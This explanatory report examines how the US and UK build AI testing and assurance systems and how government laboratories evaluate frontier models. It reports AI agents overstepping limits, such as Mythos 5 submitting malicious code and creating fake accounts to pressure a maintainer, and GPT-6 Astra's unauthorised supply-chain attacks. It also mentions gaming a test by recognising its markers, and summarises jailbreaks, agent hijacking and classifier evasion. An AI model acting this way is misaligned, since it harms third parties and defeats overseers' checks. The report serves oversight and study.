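# National systems for testing, certifying and assuring AI, and whether governments can use them to set industry practice

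## What a national testing and assurance system consists of

A national testing and assurance system is the set of institutions through which a country checks that products do what their makers claim. Industrial countries have long run such systems for electrical goods, toys, radio transmitters and meat. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and several other governments have been trying to build the equivalent for artificial intelligence. They most want to influence frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They hope that tests from state laboratories will change how these companies handle safety, security and reliability, even where no law requires it.

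### The parts

Conformity assessment, the system used for ordinary goods, covers any procedure for showing that something meets stated requirements, from a manufacturer's own declaration to outside testing and certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its parts, nearly all of which AI schemes reuse.

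Most schemes begin with a measurement laboratory, such as NIST. NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* describes how it develops metrics and evaluation methods, contributes to standards and promotes their use. Governments have also set up bodies to test AI models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, at NIST, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

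A laboratory's method becomes useful to outsiders once a committee writes it down as a standard, a document that sets out rules or test methods for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge, which excludes a manufacturer with a better steel pipe. They recommend performance standards where possible. This advice probably matters more for AI than for plumbing, since a rule that names a particular safeguard may be out of date before the committee approves it.

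Assessors then apply the standard. They may be private companies, non-profits or public laboratories, and accreditation bodies check that they are competent and impartial. In practice, the accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with an international standard and, in many cases, inspect one another, so there is no final authority above them.

The last part is whoever acts on the results, such as a buyer who will not purchase without a certificate, a regulator who can block a sale, or an insurer who charges more for cover. Without them, a developer faces no consequences for failing a test. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration combines these parts in its system for workplace equipment. It requires products to meet safety requirements but leaves the testing to private laboratories. It recognises those laboratories only if they comply with two international standards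 and its own extra rules, and it continues to audit them.

### Terms that people mix up

The vocabulary of AI policy is much looser. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. The definitions below follow the conformity-assessment tradition, or common AI usage where that tradition has no term.

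| Term | Meaning | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure | A test report |
| Evaluation | A structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves | A measured result |
| Audit | A check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information where needed | An audit report |
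| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard | A certificate |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify | Accredited status for particular tasks |
| Assurance | Evidence, checked by someone, that justifies confidence in a stated claim about an AI system or its developer | Grounds for relying on the claim |

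The most troublesome distinction is between testing a system and vouching for it. If a laboratory reports that a system leaked data three times in a thousand runs, someone must still compare that result with a requirement, decide whether it is acceptable and sign a statement. People also confuse certification with accreditation. Certifiers vouch for products and organisations, and accreditation bodies vouch for certifiers, so a company that advertises its chatbot as "accredited" is misusing the word.

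An assessor's independence is separate from its method, because parties with very different interests in the result can run the same test. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own system. StandardsPortal defines a second-party assessment as one performed or demanded by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer. A third-party assessor is independent of both developer and buyer. State laboratories do not fit neatly into one category, because a government is a second party when it tests a model it plans to buy, but acts more like a third party when it tests the same model to inform the public.

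More independent assessment costs more. Under NIST guidance, federal agencies decide how much independence they need by finding a "confidence point", which weighs the consequences of a faulty product against the cost of proving that products are sound. There is no formula for this point, so agencies estimate it by considering whether the industry has a record of meeting requirements, whether penalties or liability suits deter cheating, and how likely a recall is. Carnahan and Phelps add that a supplier's own declaration generally suits cases where failure does little harm, penalties are effective, or someone can take bad products off the market. If an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are openly released, nobody can recall the copies that users have already downloaded. This is an argument for requiring stricter checks before release than the developer's own declaration.

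### A coding agent, from claim to certificate

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision, and tells customers that the agent will not leak client data. At this stage, the company has only made a vague claim.

To measure how often a coding agent leaks client data, staff at a state laboratory build mock software projects containing invented client records, each marked with a unique string of characters. They give the agent ordinary programming jobs and hide hostile instructions in some of the projects' files. Then they search for the marked strings in places where they should never appear, such as a public code repository, an error log or a message to an outside server. They find 12 leaks in 1,000 runs.

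The laboratory publishes its method, and a standards committee of developers, buyers and testers takes it up. The committee has to decide what a research team could leave open: how many runs make a valid test, what tools the agent can use, what counts as a leak, and how many leaks are allowed for a pass. It sets that limit at two in 1,000.

An accreditation body now examines a private testing firm and finds it competent to apply this standard. The firm tests a named version of the agent. Colleagues of the testers who took no part in the testing review the report and issue a certificate. A health ministry then announces that it will not allow any coding agent on its systems without a certificate. This gives the developer, whose agent would have failed with 12 leaks, a financial reason to fix it.

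Six weeks later the company replaces the model inside the coding agent, so the certificate no longer describes the current product. Conformity assessors handle such changes through surveillance, which means repeating some or all of the checks to keep the original statement valid. For instance, private bodies that certify radio transmitters for the US Federal Communications Commission must obtain samples from suppliers or the market, test them again and report to the commission every year. Annual checks would be far too infrequent for a coding agent whose model can change within six weeks.

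Every step can go wrong without the certificate showing it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. The equivalent here would be a test that catches client records copied word for word but misses the same facts in paraphrase. Developers on the committee might push for a lenient threshold. The testing firm would like the developer's business again next year, and ministry officials may grant exemptions when a project runs late.

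### How the idea entered AI policy

Three government documents brought this kind of testing and assurance system into the debate about AI. The first was a March 2024 report on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) called for federal guidelines on audits and auditors, public investment in the people and tools needed for audits, and compulsory independent evaluation of high-risk systems. NTIA conceded that the government might not yet be able to require audits of all such systems, because the supporting ecosystem was "still immature". It also expected that requiring audits would help the ecosystem mature faster. This leaves a problem of sequence, because a mandate needs assessors, who in turn need the business it would bring them. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024)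 describes a related trade-off: strict rules on independence reduce the number of people who qualify as auditors, but looser rules may make the audits less valuable.

British officials approached AI assurance as an industry to grow. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, with an estimated £1.01 billion in gross value added. DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The number of specialist firms had risen to 84, from 17 in a 2023 government study. But the largest group, 225 of the 524 firms, was AI developers, so the total is a poor measure of how much independent checking goes on. DSIT also found that the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance and no quality infrastructure, meaning no established way to tell whether the tools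 on sale worked. It cited a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics. DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance, which followed in 2025.

In July 2025 the Trump administration gave the idea a narrower form. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains a passage headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" with five actions:

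- NIST guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations
- support for the science of measuring AI
- meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers
- secure testbeds for trying out AI systems in real-world settings
- a NIST-convened consortium to develop measurement techniques

*America's AI Action Plan* recommends that regulators, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" in applying existing law. The passage places no duty on developers. The plan also calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with the companies that build them. Some of this predates the administration. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the committee passed a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar testing centre.

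### Why governments want both public and private testing

A tester can't judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon without knowing which steps most people who try fail at. Governments keep that knowledge secret and are unlikely to share it with a commercial firm. This is why the Action Plan pairs CAISI with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The state also has legal authority to demand documents, impose fines and keep a product off the market, whereas a private assessor sees only what its contract allows.

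A public laboratory might have enough staff to test the few dozen most capable models released in a year, but not to examine every hospital triage tool, lending model and recruitment filter in the country as well. NIST advises agencies to consider whether they have the lasting resources and the "genuine need" to do such work in-house. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, relies on private certifiers for its Energy Star efficiency label. Private firms can add staff when demand rises and specialise in fields such as medical software more easily than a single government office can.

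Third-party assurance firms are weakened by their dependence on the companies they examine. DSIT concluded that they cannot produce appropriate tools without access to AI models and cooperation from developers. Some commenters on NTIA's inquiry warned that auditors can be captured by whoever pays them, even when they meet formal independence rules. NTIA held that inspection by regulators is just as important when there are independent audits. It would be sensible for the state to devise methods and test the few models where secret knowledge matters, and for accredited firms to test the rest, provided someone makes sure the firms act honestly.

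### Five routes from the state to the developer

The most direct route is for a government laboratory to test a model before release and privately tell the developer what it found, so the developer can fix the problem. This requires no law, only access and goodwill, but outsiders may never learn what the testers found or whether anyone acted on it.

Governments can influence industry practice through the requirements they set when buying AI. NTIA argued that the US government buys enough to shape market standards, and DSIT hoped to write a free self-assessment tool into British procurement policy. Procurement rules apply only to firms that want government contracts. They can also affect what private customers get if a company sells everyone the same product, but a company can avoid this by building a separate version for the government.

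Published scores can work without the developer's cooperation, at least for models that anyone can download or buy. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. But a score only has an effect if buyers, journalists or rivals care about it.

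Governments also negotiate, pressing companies to promise that they will test their models or open them to outside testers. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, made voluntary agreements with AI companies one of CAISI's tasks. Governments can get promises faster than they can pass laws, but a company can drop a promise when the pressure eases.

The remaining route is law. American rules on children's products are a full example, since they require independent testing and back it with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and recalls. Legislators who want the same for AI need a standard to cite and enough assessors to apply it, so this route depends on all the parts of the system described above.

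### Did anything change?

Bogen observes that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessment presume that it will somehow motivate institutions to reduce the risks it uncovers. That presumption needs checking, which means asking whether assessment led developers to do something they would not otherwise have done, and whether that reduced harm.

The coding agent shows why both are necessary. If the company had already fixed its leaks in March, after a bank threatened to cancel, and the ministry's rule arrived in June, the certificate documents a change that the government did not cause. If the company only trained the agent to recognise the marked records in the standard test, the agent's behaviour has changed but the company's clients are no safer. The system has worked if the company ignored the leaks until the ministry acted, then cut back the agent's access to client files, and leaks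 in real use fell.

Evidence of that kind is hard to find. A fix that closely follows a government finding is some evidence, as is a difference between developers inside a scheme and similar ones outside it, or a fall in recorded incidents. A company's statement that it found the testing valuable is weaker evidence, because companies have good reasons to be polite to governments. Tallies of certificates, assurance firms and published guidelines are not evidence on either question. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that convenes companies and civil society groups, still lists the matter as open. Its *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* asks what incentives would produce meaningful assurance in place of "performative compliance".

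The Action Plan's first-year record has the same gap. The Wilson Center reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026 and counted seven with a completed public output, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 that it could not verify from public sources. Progress was clearest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. The review found that the government has a working model evaluation function that has produced several publications, but it found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI, protect critical infrastructure or make other decisions.

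## How a government laboratory tests AI models

CAISI runs the model evaluation function that the Wilson Center found to be working. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, was testing models before release by February 2024, some months before the Americans signed their first agreements with developers, and the two have since run several evaluations together. They work in much the same way. Each agrees terms with a developer, gets access to the model, decides which dangers to test for, runs the tests, reports the findings privately to the developer, and publishes some of them.

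### The two laboratories

The British government set up its laboratory in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. It and its partners also fund outside research on making AI systems act as intended, through a £27 million programme. After the name change, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that ministers seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. He said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with them.

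The Biden administration set up the American laboratory inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, following an executive order in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's current term for AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. CAISSI must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is awkward to combine with testing the same companies' products.

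CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. For work that draws on other agencies' expertise, it chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Slides NIST (2026) presented in March list its other members as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce passes its findings to security agencies for their own use, so the public will probably see few of the findings.

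Closely held government knowledge can still end up in a product. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, on a classifier that screens conversations for signs of nuclear misuse. Anthropic has deployed it on its Claude models and reports that early data suggest it works well on real conversations.

### The agreement and the access

On 29 August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, its first with any company. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Under the memoranda, the companies also exempt government testers from the terms of service that normally forbid users to attack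 a model's protections. NIST says the institute shares its results confidentially with the companies so that they can improve their safeguards.

The agreements continued under a new president, with amendments. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the department had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI deals to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). UK AISI has its own arrangements, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

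Testers' access to a model can vary widely. A tester with an ordinary account sees only what a customer sees. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the laboratories far more than that in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company handed over safeguards that were not yet live, models with every level of protection from none to full, and internal documents about known weaknesses. Testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each attempt, so they could judge how close they had come to getting past them. OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails, and switched off particular protections during testing so that UK AISI could examine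 others separately.

### Which risks to test for

CAISI's mandate directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The laboratory also measures models' general ability in software, science and mathematics, and how easily outsiders can take control of an AI agent.

UK AISI covers a wider range. In 2026 it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, whether they disclose that they are AI when asked, and how a question's phrasing affects their tendency to flatter the user. It has also red-teamed (attacked with permission, to find weaknesses) the monitors that AI companies use on their own systems.

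CAISI gets some of its tests from outside organisations such as METR, SecureBio and RAND. NIST lists research agreements that give CAISI access to their private benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

### Running the test

For their newest joint evaluation, in July 2026, the two laboratories tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, only a week after the release.

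The testers began with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

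They then tested Kimi K3 in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

The laboratories concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They claimed no more than this because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately included for the attacker.

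For the comparison, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had to drop some tests because they had difficulty hosting Kimi K3, so its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

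### From private finding to repair

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two government laboratories had found in its systems. These accounts are the best direct evidence that government testing changes products.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. Early access let the testers learn how the system was built, and they kept testing it after its release in July. They found two flaws that they at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit because of other protections. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to its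 paper *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

From May to August, UK AISI worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. The testers repeatedly attacked a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between attacks, and the two teams met roughly every week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration mistakes that let harmful material through unchecked, and others described universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its filters further, but it does not say how long each repair took. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have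 banned an ordinary attacker.

Both laboratories tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. They found that planted text could mislead the classifiers and that some disguised harmful requests got past them. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of the second. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, and the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking that one attack. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took either.

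This is good evidence that developers acted because of the tests. In the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI's own testing had missed the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within a day of the report, so another explanation is unlikely. There is weaker evidence that the tests made anyone safer. Nobody has shown that real attackers would have found the same flaws, and OpenAI notes that UK AISI found some failures only because it had access that attackers would not have.

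The details also come almost entirely from two companies that benefit from looking cooperative. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the work took place, but mostly refer readers to the companies' posts. The repairs were all ones a company would want to make once it knew about the problem. Neither account describes a laboratory asking for a delayed launch or the removal of a profitable feature, so the episode shows little about what a private report achieves when the developer would rather not act.

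### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

UK AISI has repeated its attacks on successive models, which gives a rough measure of progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. According to CIR Magazine's summary of the results, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the red-teamers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but newer models took them longer. The testers presumably became more skilled over the same period, which makes the trend more impressive. They still broke every system they tried, and protection varied between companies.

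It is unclear how much governments contributed to this improvement. UK AISI helped strengthen some of the safeguards that it later found harder to break, but the companies also ran large programmes of their own. OpenAI alone reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards.

Later results have been mixed. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. The September test measured the model's own conduct, which can get worse while filters against human misuse improve.

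### The assessments of Chinese models

In late 2024 the two laboratories published joint pre-release evaluations of American models, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came with a technical report. Since June 2025, every assessment of a single developer's models in NIST's list of CAISI publications has concerned a Chinese company. Most of these models are open-weight, so the laboratory can download and run them on its own servers without an agreement with the developer.

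The first of these assessments appeared in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

- On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.
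- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

By its next assessment, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI could express the gap in months. Its method uses item response theory, which school examiners use to rate pupils and exam questions on one scale. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to past results, then rescales them so that a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

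NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which used nine benchmarks, gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models from two months earlier.

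An assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, followed in July. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its cyber ability was closer to the frontier, matching that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

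| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | no score | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in public code | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
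| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score almost equally on the public science and mathematics tests. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the leading American models. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the private score is probably the better guide, although the tests also measure different skills. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this evaluation and 24% in the Kimi K3 evaluation published six days later, so differences of a few points mean little.

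GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted attacks that CAISI's automated system designed for it for longer than other open-weight models did. In any case, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

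Critics can fairly object that this programme serves American trade policy. The Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick responded to the first one by saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's defenders can answer that it publishes its methods. Its GLM-5.2 assessment gives the hardware, settings, computing budgets and statistical model, and CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick those that made the model look bad. Outsiders still can't rerun the private tests, which include PortBench and the safeguard benchmarks.

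Some of CAISI's results are more persuasive than its published methods because they don't suit the trade argument. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI called DeepSeek more expensive than comparable American models, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI, which has no duty to promote American AI, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This fits CAISI's finding for GLM-5.2.

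The objection applies most strongly to what CAISI chooses to publish. A buyer can read its detailed account of GLM-5.2's weaknesses, but CAISI shares most of its findings about American models only with their developers, apart from the scores it uses for comparison. UK AISI fills part of this gap by publishing some results on American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

There is little evidence that the assessments of Chinese models have changed what developers do. None of them records that the laboratory privately reported flaws to DeepSeek or Z.ai, or that either company fixed any. The assessments may discourage some buyers, but that puts pressure on developers more slowly and less reliably than contacting a security team directly, as with OpenAI.

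### Consent, capacity and purpose

A government laboratory can easily lose access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Officials wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according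 to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). So UK AISI's access to the most capable models had depended first on a company's decision and then on the US government's.

Tests can also put a laboratory's access to models at risk. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents acted against real people who had no part in the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. Ticong counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). UK AISI had deliberately given the agents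 internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. It said this set-up did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, and UK AISI tightened its security.

A laboratory with full access to a model may still be unable to afford thorough tests. UK AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that the rate of progress among the most advanced models also appears different. A government that can't pay for long runs will therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do.

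Staffing is also a problem. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. That spring CAISI reportedly pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, after four days. OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI that would lead federal testing of the most advanced systems. The company has an interest in this proposal, since it also wants a single national regime for frontier safety.

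A new government can also change a laboratory's purpose. The 2024 memoranda built on President Biden's executive order and aimed at "safe and trustworthy" AI. Two years later, the same laboratory has a duty to secure American dominance of AI standards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported experts' doubts that either government still cared much about technical safeguards, and noted that both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

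So far, the day-to-day testing has changed less than the language used to describe it. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in the summer of 2025, after its change of name, and has since signed more developers than the Biden administration did. But the federal government has become less open. A June 2026 executive order called for a wider voluntary testing framework, and the White House finalised the framework in August but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Lutnick kept the laboratory's basic work going when he gave it a new purpose in 2025, but a later Commerce Secretary might not.

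## What a test result can establish, and how test methods become standards

Government laboratories produce scores, such as 12 leaks in 1,000 runs or 32% on ExploitBench. Buyers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe enough to use, and a score alone doesn't establish that. Someone also has to show that the test had enough trials and measured the right thing, that the model had no access to the answers, that the testers chose suitable prompts and tools, and that the product on sale still behaves like the version tested.

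### How many trials a claim needs

If an assessor runs a coding agent 300 times and it never leaks client data, its true leak rate may still be above zero. If the agent leaks in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor can find the highest leak rate still compatible with a clean record by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

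So 300 clean runs support the claim that the agent leaks in fewer than 1% of runs. A claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible for short questions but very expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task.

A pass mark doesn't remove this uncertainty. The imaginary standard for coding agents allowed at most two leaks in 1,000 runs. An agent that leaks in five of every 1,000 runs on average would still pass about one time in eight. If its developer could commission five tests and show customers only the best report, the agent would have a nearly even chance of being certified.

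These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the assessor instead runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent does much the same thing each time it attempts a given task, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would. The upper bound then rises from 1% towards 10%.

Comparisons between models have error bars too. Suppose one model answers 92% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 95% of a separate 500. The standard error of the difference is √(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.95 × 0.05/500), or about 1.56 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.05. The observed gap is 3 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 6, so the test hasn't established which model is better.

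Giving both models the same 500 questions helps narrow the margin of error. If the stronger model correctly answers 20 questions that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one correctly answers five that the stronger one misses, the gap is still 3 percentage points, but the margin shrinks to about 1.9 points, which is small enough to rank the models.

Evaluators also have to decide which accuracy the margin of error refers to. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, NIST's report AI 800-3 separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and need different calculations. Buyers nearly always care about the wider population, since real users won't ask the benchmark's questions. NIST's report favours generalised linear mixed models, a family of regressions that includes CAISI's item response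 method and can estimate an AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These regressions give more precise error bars than simple averages if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough to describe how an AI system behaves. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a random tenth, because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

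### Whether the test measures what it names

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them. The questions tested knowledge, and laboratory work also requires manual skill. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

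Researchers can more directly measure how much an AI model helps novices by running a randomised controlled trial. They give the model to some participants, leave the others with ordinary resources such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. Evaluators call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for these trials, borrowed from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It starts from four established kinds of validity and adds a fifth principle about transparency, repeatability and verification.

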